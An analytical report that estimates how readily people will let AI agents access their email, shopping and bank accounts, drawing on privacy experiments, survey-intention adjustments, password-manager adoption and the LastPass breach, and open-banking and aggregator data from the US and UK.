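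People can also miss a privacy problem in a message they are reading. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?*, had 300 people write a message, such as an email reply, and compare it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive details. Forty-eight percent preferred the agent's draft or thought the two equally good. Participants later rated how harmful it would be to reveal each detail. By those ratings, harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% in the participants' own messages to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who thought the two equally good had sent it too.

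If poor information is the main cause, acceptance rates will be high but unstable. A well-publicised theft through an agent could make millions of people aware of the risk at once, and the forecast should then include a chance that users disconnect their agents en masse. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. After they pointed out the leaks, trust in the agent fell significantly in two of the four groups they had sorted participants into. Their results also suggest that "act after confirmation" protects users less than its name implies, because a user may confirm a message without noticing what is wrong with it.

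#### Interface design and resignation

Some critics blame the companies that design the choice. *Caring about privacy but accepting cookies?* (2022), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. People don't read them all, so the layout of the screen determines much of what they choose. A forecast should therefore state which design it assumes. In the gift card experiment, changing only which card people started with shifted the result by 42 percentage points, a larger difference than most surveys of agents find between any two age groups. If a regulator or phone maker changes the default, delegation could change more than it would through a gradual shift in attitudes.

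Other people may be resigned to having little privacy. Acquisti and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept offers for their data more readily, and end up with even less privacy. That fits the finding that only 9.7% of shoppers who started without anonymity gave up two dollars to get it. HIIG also reports research by Kirsten Martin which found that consumers can be as concerned about privacy after using a website as before, so their acceptance doesn't show that they have stopped worrying.

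Resignation would keep the near-term forecast high, because resigned people still click "allow", but it makes the long-term forecast more sensitive to new alternatives. Resigned users might quickly switch to an agent that did the same job with narrower access and no extra effort, much as iPhone users began refusing tracking once it took one tap.

#### The reverse gap

People who sound indifferent to privacy may also protect themselves more than their answers suggest. Colnago and colleagues collected 77 protective behaviours, nearly all from ordinary people's answers, and asked each of 255 Americans about ten of them. On average, respondents had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, 73 people answered questions about their attitudes, and most of them expressed at least one dismissive opinion despite having protected their privacy. For example, 23% agreed that "My life is an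 open book", but 99% wanted to keep at least some aspects of their lives private.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because it counts people who acted even once, the respondents reported their own behaviour, and they named privacy as their main motive in only 30% of answers. Someone may clear their browser history to free up disk space, for example. But motive matters little to a forecaster if the behaviour still limits what an agent can reach. Colnago and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues with internet-connected devices, in which participants disclosed less than they had said they would.

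The reverse gap is therefore a reason to discount some of the "yes" answers, especially those about the deepest access. A person who tells a pollster that an agent could run their email may connect only a spare address or leave confirmation switched on. The total number of people who delegate might hardly change, even as fewer let an agent act without asking.

### People overstate what they will adopt

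Market researchers have a separate reason to lower a survey's count of "yes" answers. A typical survey describes a new product and asks whether people would definitely buy it, probably buy it, might or might not, probably not or definitely not. Respondents can say yes without committing to anything. They also picture a product that works, and leave out the evening it takes to set up or the chance that they will forget about it.

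Jamieson and Bass (1989), in *Adjusting Stated Intention Measures to Predict Trial Purchase of New Products*, compared ways of converting these answers into the share who actually try a product. The usual method gives each answer a weight, which stands for the fraction of people in that group who will follow through. Companies get the weights by checking old surveys against later sales. For teams without such a history, Ulrich and Eppinger's textbook *Product Design and Development* suggests these:

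| Answer | Usual range | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely would buy | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Probably would buy | 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 |
| All other answers | | 0 |

If 10% of respondents say "definitely" and 30% say "probably", the forecast is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 10%, a quarter of the 40% who gave either answer. This forecast applies only to people who know about the product and can get it. If they make up half of the population, the forecast for everyone is 5%.

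Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (2007) that stated intentions track purchases more closely for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than long ones, and for a specific brand than for a whole category. Most surveys about agents ask about an unfamiliar kind of product, are used for forecasts that run for years, and name no brand, so the weights are less reliable here. They might be too high or too low, because a weak correlation doesn't show whether the total will be an overestimate or an underestimate.

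The weights predict early trial, and people who first said "probably not" may later adopt a product that works well. A 2026 survey discounted with these weights is therefore better evidence about adoption in 2027 than about the largest share of people who would ever adopt.

### Both corrections applied to 23%

In Visa's survey, 23% of Americans said they would trust generative AI to handle payments. This is a generous estimate of how many intend to use it that way, since people can trust something without intending to use it, but it is enough to illustrate the method.

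Visa did not report how firm these answers were. In the FCA's British survey, about a fifth of the people willing to let AI act alone on their finances said "definitely". Applying that split to Visa's 23% gives 4.6% "definitely" and 18.4% "probably". With the default weights, 0.4 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 18.4, or about 5.5% of adults, would follow through. That is about 24% of the people who said yes.

The privacy correction works on the other 77%. Some of them would like an agent to do the job but are worried about access, and the experiments suggest that part of this group will relent when a real agent asks at a convenient moment. Others have no use for the product, and no connection screen will change that. The corrected share is

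follow-through rate × (stated yes + worried people who relent).

The estimate below assumes that one-third of people who say they would refuse access will grant it anyway. This is a guess based on the gift card experiment, where describing the $12 card first cut the share who chose anonymity from 42.2% to 26.7%, a drop of a little over a third. One-third is probably too high for accounts that hold money.

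| | Worry is the main obstacle | Lack of use is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stated yes | 23% | 23% |
| Said no mainly out of worry | 60% | 15% |
| Relent when asked (one-third of the worried) | 20% | 5% |
| Willing in total | 43% | 28% |
| Follow-through rate | 60% | 24% |
| **Corrected share** | **26%** | **7%** |

The 60% follow-through rate is also an assumption. It applies to people who want the task done and already have the agent in an app they use every day, so connecting an account takes a minute. The 24% rate applies to a product that people still have to seek out, set up and find a reason to use.

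The total correction is upward by 3 points in the first column and downward by 16 in the second. The upward result is fragile. With a follow-through rate of 60%, the corrected figure exceeds the stated 23% only if at least a quarter of the worried people change their minds. With a rate of 24%, which is ordinary for a new product, 73 of every 77 people who did not say yes would have to change their minds, so no plausible privacy correction can make the total positive.

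Researchers can help distinguish the two situations by asking refusers for their main reason and whether they would want the job done if the agent were perfectly safe. Until someone asks Visa's respondents these questions, the second column is the better guide for the public as a whole. Paying by card or phone already takes seconds, so many people have little to gain from an agent that pays for them. The first column suits the narrower group of people who already use an agent and are asked for access halfway through a task they care about.

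## Password managers as a precedent

The follow-through rates of 24% and 60% are assumptions, but the history of password managers, which store a person's passwords and fill them in at login, offers a check on them. Someone who uses a password manager for everything has given one program the passwords to their email, shopping and bank accounts. That is probably more accounts than most people would connect to an agent, and as with an agent, one failure could expose them all.

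The main difference from an AI agent is that a password manager stores passwords but doesn't decide how to use them. The user still chooses the site, acts on it and sees the result, so a manager can't misread an instruction or buy the wrong item. Dedicated managers may also encrypt passwords on the user's device so that the provider can't read them, according to SC Media's *Majority of users still store passwords in browsers, survey finds* (2026). An agent on a company's servers can't work that way, because it has to open the account to do its job. Password managers are therefore good evidence of how readily people will keep all their passwords in one place, but not of how readily they will trust software to act for them.

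### How fast use has grown

Two American organisations, Pew Research Center and Consumer Reports, have repeatedly asked random samples of adults about password managers. *Americans and Cybersecurity*, published in January 2017, contains Pew's first figure, which comes from interviews held between 30 March and 3 May 2016 (AFP, 2017). Pew asked again for *Americans and Privacy* (2019) and *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023). Consumer Reports published its figures in the *2022 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2022) and the *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2025).

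| Survey | What it asked about | Sample and base | Use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, spring 2016 | Ever using password management software | 1,040 adults, result for those online | 12% |
| Pew, June 2019 | Using "a password manager, such as LastPass or iCloud Keychain" | 4,272, all adults | 20% |
| Pew, May 2023 | Same | 5,101, all adults | 32% |
| Consumer Reports, June 2019 | Using a manager that automatically creates and stores a very strong password for each account | 1,004, by phone, without "not applicable" answers | 36% |
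| Consumer Reports, June 2022 | Same | 2,103, by web and phone, same exclusion | 39% |
| Consumer Reports, May 2023 | Same | 2,000, same exclusion | 37% |
| Consumer Reports, May 2024 | Same | 2,022, same exclusion | 36% |
| Consumer Reports, May 2025 | Same | 2,333, same exclusion | 42% |

Pew's figure for password manager use rose by 8 percentage points in the 3.2 years to June 2019 (2.5 points a year) and by 12 points in the next 3.9 years (3.1 points a year). The second rate is more reliable because Pew asked the same question at the start and end of that period. The 2019 question, unlike the 2016 one, named iCloud Keychain, which comes with Apple's devices, and that may have prompted some people to say yes.

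Consumer Reports and Pew found different growth rates for password manager use. From June 2019 to May 2023, Pew's figure rose from 20% to 32%, or about 3 points a year, while Consumer Reports' figure rose from 36% to 37%. Pew is the better guide to that period because Consumer Reports warns that its 2019 phone survey may not be fully comparable with its later ones. From June 2022 to May 2025, Consumer Reports' figure rose by 3 points, or about 1 point a year. A forecaster can reasonably take 1 to 3 points a year as the range.

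The share of Americans who use a password manager is less disputed than its growth. Verasight's *Password managers are the top tool Americans use to guard their browsing* (2024) put it at 35% in May 2024, almost the same as Consumer Reports' 36% that month. Use varies with age, much as willingness to use agents does. In Pew's 2023 survey, 49% of adults under 30 used a manager, compared with 37% of those aged 30–49 and a quarter or fewer of those over 50. Use barely varied with worry about what companies do with personal data, at 33% among the least concerned and 30% among the most concerned.

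### Tools people already had

Some password managers are stand-alone products, such as LastPass and 1Password, which people have to find and install. Others come with a phone's operating system or a web browser and offer to save a password as the user types it.

*2024 Password Manager Industry Report and Statistics* (2024), from the review site Security.org, draws on an online poll of 1,000 adults and separates Google's and Apple's password managers from the rest. Among people who used a manager, the share who mainly used Google's or Apple's rose from 15% in 2021 to 40% in 2022 and 55% in 2024. Overall use in Security.org's polls rose from 21% of adults in 2022 to 36% in 2024. The share of all adults who mainly used Google's or Apple's therefore rose from about 8.4% (0.40 × 21) to 19.8% (0.55 × 36), while the share who mainly used any other manager rose from 12.6% to 16.2%. Google's and Apple's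 managers account for 11.4 of the 15 points of growth, or about three-quarters.

The overall rise in those polls is suspect because most of it came between 2022 and 2023, when Consumer Reports found no growth. But using Consumer Reports' totals instead makes the built-in tools look even more important. Google and Apple would have gained about 4 points between 2022 and 2024, and the other managers would have lost about 7.

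These figures also leave out people who let a browser save their passwords but don't think of it as a password manager. In Pew's 2023 survey, 58% of adults saved passwords in their browser at least sometimes, including 34% who did so often or always, while 32% said they used a password manager. In a 2026 survey of more than 7,800 people in eight countries by NordPass, which sells a stand-alone manager, 40% to 50% stored passwords in a browser, according to SC Media. An agent that comes with a phone could similarly gain access to accounts without its users deciding to adopt an agent.

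The University of Southern California (USC) offers everyone there 1Password, a stand-alone password manager, for free, but few people use it. Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Replication*, surveyed 437 USC students and staff. About 94% used a password manager of some kind, but only 15% used the free one, and only 35% had known about the offer. The survey probably overstates general use, since people who know about password managers were more likely to answer it.

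The USC survey repeated an earlier one at George Washington University, which was considering a similar offer. At George Washington, 71% of people who used a password manager and 56% of those who didn't said they would be likely to take a free one. Since 77% already used a manager, that is about 68% overall. If people at USC had felt the same, 15% actual use would mean a follow-through rate of 22% (15/68). Among those who knew about USC's offer, about 43% used it (15/35), which would mean a follow-through rate of 63% (43/68).

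Those results are close to the assumed 24% and 60%, but partly by luck. About 47% of USC's participants were likely to take a free manager, a smaller share than at George Washington. Using the USC answers raises the two rates to 32% and over 90%. People who wanted a manager may also have been more likely to hear about the offer. The lower rate holds up reasonably well, but the higher one could be almost anything above 50%.

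### Why people use them, and why they don't

*Why people (don't) use password managers effectively* (Pearman, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 30 people, including non-users, users of built-in managers and users of stand-alone ones. Convenience mattered more to users of built-in managers, and security mattered more to people who had sought out a separate product. Thirty interviews can't show how common each motive is, but larger surveys also point to convenience. *Why Users (Don't) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution* (Mayer, Munyendo and colleagues) reports the George Washington survey of 277 people, in which perceived ease of use was the strongest predictor of using a manager. It was also a significant predictor in the USC survey, though only 27 respondents used no manager, too few to measure the effect well.

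In the Security.org poll, 78% of users said they had more passwords than they could easily remember, and 32% said they wanted their passwords encrypted. Non-users gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for not using a manager | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Not sure they need one | 37% |
| Don't believe managers are secure | 23% |
| Don't know how they work | 16% |
| Think they cost too much | 9% |
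| Think they are too hard to set up | 9% |

Lack of need therefore keeps more people from using password managers than distrust does, which supports treating it as the main obstacle to agents too. Non-users also tend to sound more persuadable than they are. In 2023, 71% of them told Security.org they were open to using a manager. This open group made up about 47% of all adults, yet use rose by only 2 points over the following year. A survey finding that 70% of people are "open to" agents may likewise overstate how many will adopt them.

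Distrust is strongest among older people. Ray, Wolf and colleagues (2020) put Pearman's questions to 26 people over 60 in *Why Older Adults (Don't) Use Password Managers*. Like Pearman's interviewees, they feared that one break-in would expose every account. They were warier of keeping passwords in the cloud or copying them between devices, though a family member's recommendation could persuade them to use a password manager.

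Some people deal with this fear by using a manager but keeping their most important passwords out of it. Charnsethikul and colleagues cite this finding from *Would You Give the Same Priority to the Bank and a Game?* (Höltervennhoff, Klivan and colleagues, 2023). Agent users may do the same and connect a shopping account but not a bank account. Any forecast based on the share of people who use password managers would therefore be too high for the accounts that matter most.

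### The LastPass breach

In 2022 LastPass had the kind of failure these people feared. An attacker compromised a senior engineer's home computer, used it to get into the company's backup storage, and copied data between 8 and 22 September, according to *LastPass breach update* (2023). In December LastPass admitted that the attacker had taken a backup of customers' vaults, the files that hold their passwords. Sophos reported in *LastPass finally admits they did steal your password vaults after all* that the attacker also got names, billing addresses and phone numbers.

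The passwords in the vaults were still encrypted, but anyone with a copy could keep guessing a customer's master password for years. Closing the account or choosing a new master password did not protect the stolen copy, so customers had to change the passwords inside it one by one. In a 2023 interview with Cybersecurity Dive, LastPass chief executive Karim Toubba said the company knew of no customer who had suffered a further break-in because of the theft. In March 2025, however, Proton, which sells a competing password manager, updated its *Lessons from LastPass* to present as confirmed that thieves had cracked stolen master passwords and used them in a series of six-figure thefts from dozens of victims.

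It is hard to tell how many customers LastPass lost. Proton says it had over 33 million registered users around the time of the breach, while SlashGear's *Think Twice Before Trusting This Password Manager With Your Info* later put it at about 20 million individuals and 100,000 businesses. Registered users can include people who stopped using the service long ago, so the difference doesn't show how many left. Toubba did acknowledge that the attack had affected the business.

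Security.org's polls are the only consistent measure of LastPass's share of users, and they show no fall after the admission.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass as main manager, share of users | 21% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

Security.org blames the big drop between 2021 and 2022 on well-publicised breaches, but LastPass admitted the theft of the vaults only after the 2022 poll, so that admission can't explain the drop. The samples are also small. If about 1,000 people took part in 2022, only about 210 of them used a password manager. The margin of error on the change from 2022 to 2024 is about 5 points, so LastPass could have lost a third of its share without the loss showing clearly in the polls.

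Overall use barely changed. Consumer Reports' figure was 39% six months before the admission and 37% five months after it, a difference well within the margin of error of about 3 points. That rules out a fall of much more than 5 points, but not a pause in growth, since the figure was still only 36% in 2024 before it reached 42% in 2025. The breach may not have caused the pause, though, because the figure had also grown slowly before the breach.

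A severe breach seems to move some customers to other providers, perhaps delay growth by a year or two, and have no visible lasting effect on total use. The number who switch is probably small, since only 8% of password manager users in the 2024 poll had changed provider in the past year.

The response to the LastPass thefts is evidence against the idea that one well-publicised theft would make large numbers of people disconnect their agents, but people may give up agents more readily than password managers. Someone who gives up a password manager still needs another way to store more passwords than they can remember, whereas someone who gives up an agent can go back to paying bills by hand. The LastPass thefts also came to light slowly and affected few people, so they were much easier to ignore than an agent emptying thousands of bank accounts in a day would be.

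### What this implies for agents

The first estimates below are for any standing access to an account, and they set a ceiling for the rest. The lower rows are that ceiling multiplied by 30/36 for power to act and by 20/36 for power to act without asking, because willingness fell by those ratios in the FCA's survey as the access deepened.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, any access | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
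| Added between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 | 2 points | 6 points | 18 points |
| Ceiling, any access | 42% | 50% | 72% |
| Ceiling, power to act | 35% | 42% | 60% |
| Ceiling, acting without asking | 23% | 28% | 40% |

The low growth rate comes from Consumer Reports' figures since 2022, and the central rate comes from Pew's figures between 2019 and 2023. Pew's is the better central estimate because it covers an earlier stage of adoption, and agents are at an even earlier stage. The high rate comes from passkeys, digital credentials that phones and websites offer at login to replace passwords. Companies introduced passkeys in 2022. In May 2025, Consumer Reports found that 81% of adults used multifactor authentication and that 33% of those had a passkey. That is about 27% of adults in three years, or 9 percentage points a year. Some of them may have confused a passkey with an ordinary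 PIN, since Security.org found only 10% using passkeys or similar devices in 2024.

The low ceiling is the 42% of adults who say they use a password manager. It assumes that password managers have stopped spreading, which is unlikely after a 6-point rise in a year. The high ceiling is the 72% who save passwords in a browser at least rarely. The central ceiling, 50%, lies between the 42% who say they use a manager and the 58% who save passwords in a browser at least sometimes.

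The strongest reason to raise the forecast growth rate is the success of built-in tools. If phones and browsers offer an agent when it would save the user some trouble, its use could grow more like that of passkeys than that of LastPass. A reason to lower the rate is that only 12% of online adults used a stand-alone password manager in 2016, when such products had been on sale for well over a decade. Agents that people must find and connect themselves could spread just as slowly.

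The ceiling could be higher for agents because they can do far more than fill in a password, and people who see no need for a password manager may see a need for an agent. But nearly seven in ten Americans told Pew they felt overwhelmed by their passwords, yet only a minority said they used a manager. Few people feel that overwhelmed by paying for things online. Agents can also make mistakes that a password manager can't, so until they have a long record of handling money safely, the ceiling for letting them act without asking should stay nearer 23% than 40%.

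## Financial aggregators as a precedent

Financial aggregators have more access than password managers, because they also read what is in the accounts. With a customer's permission, they collect data from several banks and supply it to budgeting apps, payment apps and lenders. At least 100 million Americans had agreed to this kind of access by 2022, so aggregators are the closest precedent for letting an AI agent into an account. The main difference is that an aggregator's software follows fixed instructions and mostly reads data, whereas an agent chooses its own steps.

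### From shared passwords to tokens

For years, customers usually connected a bank account to an app by picking their bank from a list and typing in their online banking username and password. The aggregator's software then logged in to the bank's website as the customer, copied the balances and transactions, and passed them to the app. This method is called screen scraping. The aggregator usually kept the password so that it could keep logging in. It could also do nearly everything the customer could do in the account, although it only needed to read the data.

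The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, lists the spread of shared passwords and the collection of too much data among the risks of screen scraping. But the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) also credits the method with the fast growth of data sharing in the United States. Banks didn't have to build or agree to anything, because aggregators used the customer's own login page.

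Access tokens later replaced much of this password sharing. The customer signs in on the bank's website and chooses which accounts to share, so the aggregator never sees the password. The bank can also tell the aggregator's visits from the customer's, which makes it easier to block the aggregator or charge it for access.

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit whose members include banks and aggregators, maintains the main standard for these connections in North America. According to FDX (2026), most data sharing there now uses it. The American Bankers Association (2024) called screen scraping "still regrettably common".

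### People, accounts and connections in the United States

Yodlee, one of the first aggregators, started in 1999 and sold its service mainly to banks and other financial companies, so many of its users never saw its name. Mint, a free budgeting website, opened in 2007 and at first got its bank data through Yodlee. It had about 1.5 million users when the software company Intuit agreed to buy it in 2009, and Intuit claimed more than 20 million by 2016. In 2021, about 3.6 million people used Mint in a typical month. Although these last two figures are five years apart, they suggest that most people who signed up had stopped using it. Intuit closed Mint in March 2024.

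Plaid, founded in 2013, connects bank accounts to other companies' apps, such as the payment app Venmo. When Visa agreed to buy Plaid in January 2020, in a deal that later collapsed, it said that one in four people with a US bank account had used Plaid.

The CFPB's estimate for the whole market is at least 100 million people, or about 38% of the roughly 260 million adults in the US in 2022. It counts everyone who had ever authorised access, including people who had since deleted the app. The CFPB also estimates that third parties accessed or tried to access accounts 50 billion to 100 billion times that year. With 100 million users, that would be 500 to 1,000 times per person, or about 1.4 to 2.7 times a day. Few people check a budget that often, so much of this access probably happened when the customer wasn't using the app.

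FDX's counts appear to show rapid adoption. They come from FF News' *Financial Data Exchange announces widespread adoption of U.S. open-banking AP* (2019), Carpenter's testimony to Congress (2021), and FDX's own statements.

| Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5.26 million | Consumers | FF News |
| September 2021 | 22 million | Consumer accounts | Carpenter |
| Autumn 2022 | 42 million | Consumer accounts | FDX |
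| Spring 2024 | 76 million | Customer connections | FDX |
| April 2025 | 114 million | Customer connections | FDX |
| April 2026 | More than 114 million | Customer accounts | FDX |

The unit changes from people to accounts to connections and back to accounts. Someone with a checking account and a credit card, each connected to two apps, could count as one person, two accounts or four connections. The 2026 figure repeats the 2025 figure under a different name, so it may not be a new count.

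Much of the growth also comes from people who were already sharing their data. In 2022, FDX said nearly 10 million accounts had "transitioned" to its standard since June. It had 42 million accounts that autumn, when at least 100 million people had already authorised access by some method. A forecaster who used the rise from 5 million to 114 million to measure how quickly Americans came to accept aggregators would therefore badly overestimate the speed.

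### The British figures

The UK has a more consistent record because its nine largest banks report their figures every month. Since January 2018, under a system called open banking, these banks have had to let regulated companies read a customer's account data or start payments from the account if the customer agrees.

The early figures come from *Three years since PSD2 marked the start of Open Banking* (2021), by OBIE, the organisation that set up the system, and from Behr's *Open Banking Hits 5m UK User Milestone* (2022). The later figures come from OBIE under its current name, Open Banking Limited, and from *Open banking in 2025*, by its data scientist, Joachim.

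| Date | Active "users" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 1 million | OBIE |
| August 2020 | 2 million | OBIE |
| January 2022 | 5 million | Behr |
| March 2025 | 13.3 million | Open Banking Limited |
| December 2025 | 16.5 million | Joachim |
| June 2026 | 18.8 million | Open Banking Limited |

"Active" means that an app used a data connection, or the customer made an open banking payment, during the month. The count includes small businesses, and someone who uses open banking at two banks appears twice. *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users* (Joachim, 2025) equated 15.1 million users with nearly one in three UK adults, but according to a note in the article, the figure counts connections.

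Open Banking Limited put the 13.3 million at 18.4% of online accounts, which implies about 72 million accounts (13.3/0.184) in a country with roughly 55 million adults. If the number of accounts hasn't changed, the 18.8 million connections in June 2026 are 26% of them. Dividing by adults instead gives 34%, which would be right only if nobody was counted twice and no businesses were included. The true share of adults at these banks is probably closer to 26%.

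The figures also leave out newer banks. Open Banking Limited notes that Monzo, an app-based bank outside the nine, reported that 6.1 million of its 9.0 million customers (68%) had used open banking. But this counts anyone who had ever used it, and many of them may also appear in the other banks' figures.

### Reading data and starting payments

At first, most people used open banking to share data. Payments overtook data sharing in August 2023, according to Open Banking Limited.

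| | Reading data | Starting payments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active users, 2021 | 75% | About 25% |
| Share of online customers, January 2024 | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Share of active users, July 2025 | About 45% | 55% |
| Growth in connections during 2025 | 35% | 36% |
| Growth in requests to banks during 2025 | 24% | 53% |

A small number of people both read data and start payments, so the shares are approximate. If the 2021 split still applied to the 5 million users in January 2022, the number reading data nearly doubled by July 2025, from about 3.8 million to 6.8 million, while the number starting payments grew more than sixfold, from about 1.3 million to 8.3 million.

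People were therefore at least as ready to let a third party start a payment as to let it read their statements. This could still fit the surveys, in which people become less willing as an agent gains power, if many people consider a single payment safer than a lasting data connection. The customer normally approves an open banking payment in their bank's app, and the permission ends once the money moves, whereas a data connection lets the third party keep reading the account for months.

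Variable recurring payments are closer to an agent that acts without asking. Open Banking Limited explains that the customer agrees in advance to an end date and a maximum amount per day, week, month or year, and the third party can then make payments within those limits. Variable recurring payments rose from 13% of open banking payments in March 2025 to 19% in June 2026, when there were 7.73 million of them. Most are "sweeping" payments, which move money between the customer's own accounts.

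Open Banking Limited doesn't say how many people made sweeping payments. If each user made one that month, people would have given this permission on 7.73 million accounts, or about 11% of the total. If each user made one a week, the figure would be about 1.8 million, or 2.5%. In the FCA's survey, 16% said they would use an AI to move money under preset rules. Even the 11% upper limit for actual use is lower than that, and a sweeping payment can't go to a stranger.

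### What users thought they had agreed to

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, surveyed users of financial apps in 2019. About 80% weren't fully aware that the app or another company might store their bank username and password. In its 2021 survey, 78% didn't know that aggregators could keep collecting data after the user had closed or deleted the app.

The owners of The Clearing House compete with some of these apps and gain from making them look risky. "Not fully aware" also covers people who had some idea of what was happening. But Open Banking Limited, which exists to promote data sharing, also acknowledges that many consumers and small businesses do not fully understand the technology, and for this reason it considers surveys "inherently unreliable" for measuring adoption. For example, someone who sees a bank balance in Apple Wallet may not know that it got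 there through open banking.

Plaid's users made a similar complaint in court, alleging that Plaid had shown them login screens that looked like their own bank's and had taken more data than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2021 to pay $58 million, delete some data and explain its role more clearly. The settlement, which a judge approved in 2022, covered tens of millions of people. It doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but some of these people may have believed they were giving their password only to their bank, so the number of connections can't be treated as the number of informed decisions.

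### How far behaviour exceeded stated willingness

The closest survey figures on willingness to share bank data are about sharing it with AI. In SEON's 2026 survey, 15% of US adults said they would share financial information with an AI agent. By 2022, at least 38% had already given a third party access to a financial account. Some of this 23-point gap must come from the mention of AI, since a person can distrust an agent and still use a budgeting app.

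In the UK, there is almost no gap between people's stated willingness to share financial data with an AI and their actual use of data connections. In the FCA's survey, 13% of respondents said they would give an AI real-time access to their financial data. An estimated 12% to 14% of online accounts had a data connection in use in June 2026, assuming the split between data and payments has stayed about where it was in July 2025.

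The American and British results probably differ more because of how people were counted than because of national character. The American figure includes everyone who ever agreed, while the British one includes only connections used that month. Monzo's 68% suggests that a British count of everyone who had ever used open banking would be far higher, although that count would include payments. Stated willingness may therefore predict fairly well how many people are using a connection at a given time, but greatly underestimate how many have ever granted one. If old grants stay valid, the number of people who have ever granted access matters more for security.

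### How the banks resisted

Banks objected to losing control over who logged in to their systems, and some of the apps also competed with them for customers. In autumn 2015, several of the largest US banks temporarily cut off or slowed aggregators' access. In 2019, a security change at PNC, another large bank, stopped many customers from connecting their accounts through the aggregator Plaid, and PNC pointed them to Zelle, a payment service that banks own. TD Bank and PNC sued Plaid in 2020 over login screens that resembled the banks' own.

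These disputes inconvenienced many customers but did not stop the growth. Tokens gave banks the new option of charging for data. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told aggregators it would charge them for customer data, and in September Plaid agreed to pay.

Federal law was supposed to settle how people could share their financial data. Section 1033 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 gives people a right to that data in electronic form, but the CFPB took until October 2024 to issue a full rule. The rule required banks to supply the data free of charge through a dedicated interface, and banks could not comply by allowing screen scraping instead. A permission would expire after a year unless the customer renewed it. The largest banks had until April 2026 to comply, and the smallest ones covered had until April 2030.

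The Bank Policy Institute (2023), which represents large banks, had told the CFPB that it supported customers' ability to connect their accounts securely, but it sued as soon as the rule came out. According to SPPI (2025), an advocacy group that opposes price controls on bank data, the CFPB then decided under new leadership to reconsider the rule, and a federal court froze the deadlines in 2025. The April 2026 deadline therefore passed without any bank having to comply.

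As of August 2026, the CFPB had not yet issued a replacement open-banking rule. *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reported that the administration was reviewing a proposal, and *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the terms, according to *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026). *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Law360) reports that banks have begun trying to keep AI agents out of customer accounts.

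Fees affect adoption mostly by changing what apps offer. A company that pays each time it reads an account has a reason to read less often and to drop free products that earn little. A forecast for US bank accounts should allow for slower growth if the new rule permits high fees. Section 1033 does not cover email or shopping accounts.

### The estimate from this precedent

The estimates below follow the same method as those for password managers, with the same FCA ratios for the deeper ceilings.

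| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, any access | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 6 points |
| Added between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 | 3 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| Ceiling, any access | 26% | 38% | 68% |
| Ceiling, power to act | 22% | 32% | 57% |
| Ceiling, acting without asking | 14% | 21% | 38% |

The low growth rate is the US figure of 38% spread over the 23 years from Yodlee's start to 2022. The central rate comes from British data connections, which rose from 7.2% of online customers in January 2024 to about 13% of accounts in June 2026. The high rate comes from all British open banking use since March 2025. It is probably too high for standing access because it includes people who made a single payment.

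The low ceiling assumes that British use stops growing at its June 2026 level, and the high one assumes that everyone comes to resemble Monzo's customers. The central ceiling is the share of Americans who had authorised access by 2022. That share has probably grown since, but it includes people whose access has ended, so the two errors partly cancel.

The central growth rate is close to the password-manager rate of 3 points a year, but the central ceiling is 12 points lower. The ceiling for agents acting without asking is the least certain, because four years after British banks had to start offering sweeping payments, at most 11% of accounts used them, and 2.5% is an equally defensible estimate.

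### Did people accept the access or just want the app?

The main objection to using this precedent is that few people set out to share their bank data. They wanted to split a restaurant bill or get a loan, and the app required a connection to their bank account. The adoption rate would then measure demand for the apps and be only weak evidence of how comfortable people were with the access.

Much of the evidence suggests that uptake of open banking depends on the products that use it. In the first half of 2022, Open Banking Limited estimated that 9.2% of online banking customers in the UK were using open banking, compared with 1.3% in Italy. Both countries introduced it under the same European directive, but Britons had more products that used it. That seems a likelier explanation than Britons being seven times as relaxed about their bank data. British small businesses also took up open banking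 faster than consumers did, largely because their accounting software used it to import transactions, according to FF News' *New Impact Report sees significant growth in open banking payments*.

Making permissions easier to keep had less visible effect. In November 2021 the FCA removed a rule requiring customers to renew their data permissions with the bank every 90 days (OBIE, *5 million users*, 2022), but data use levelled off in 2022 and 2023. Growth returned at about the time Apple added bank balances to its wallet, though Open Banking Limited has not confirmed that Apple's change was the cause.

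The objection is therefore largely right, but it doesn't make the precedent useless. The share of people who connect an account is

share who want a product that needs access × share of those who accept the access.

In the US, at least 38% of adults who wanted such a product accepted the access. That figure assumes every adult wanted one. The true share was probably much higher, since many adults had no use for these apps. If only half had wanted one, 76% of them would have accepted. Some people could also avoid sharing a password by waiting a few days for two tiny test deposits and typing in the amounts, so not everyone who connected an account had been forced to.

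This high rate of acceptance among people who want the task done carries over to agents, but the demand does not, so forecasters have to estimate it separately for each type of account. A payment app is nearly useless without a source of money, but an agent can do plenty of work without access to a bank account. Demand for connecting bank accounts to agents could therefore be lower than it was for aggregators, even if agents become more popular than budgeting apps ever were.

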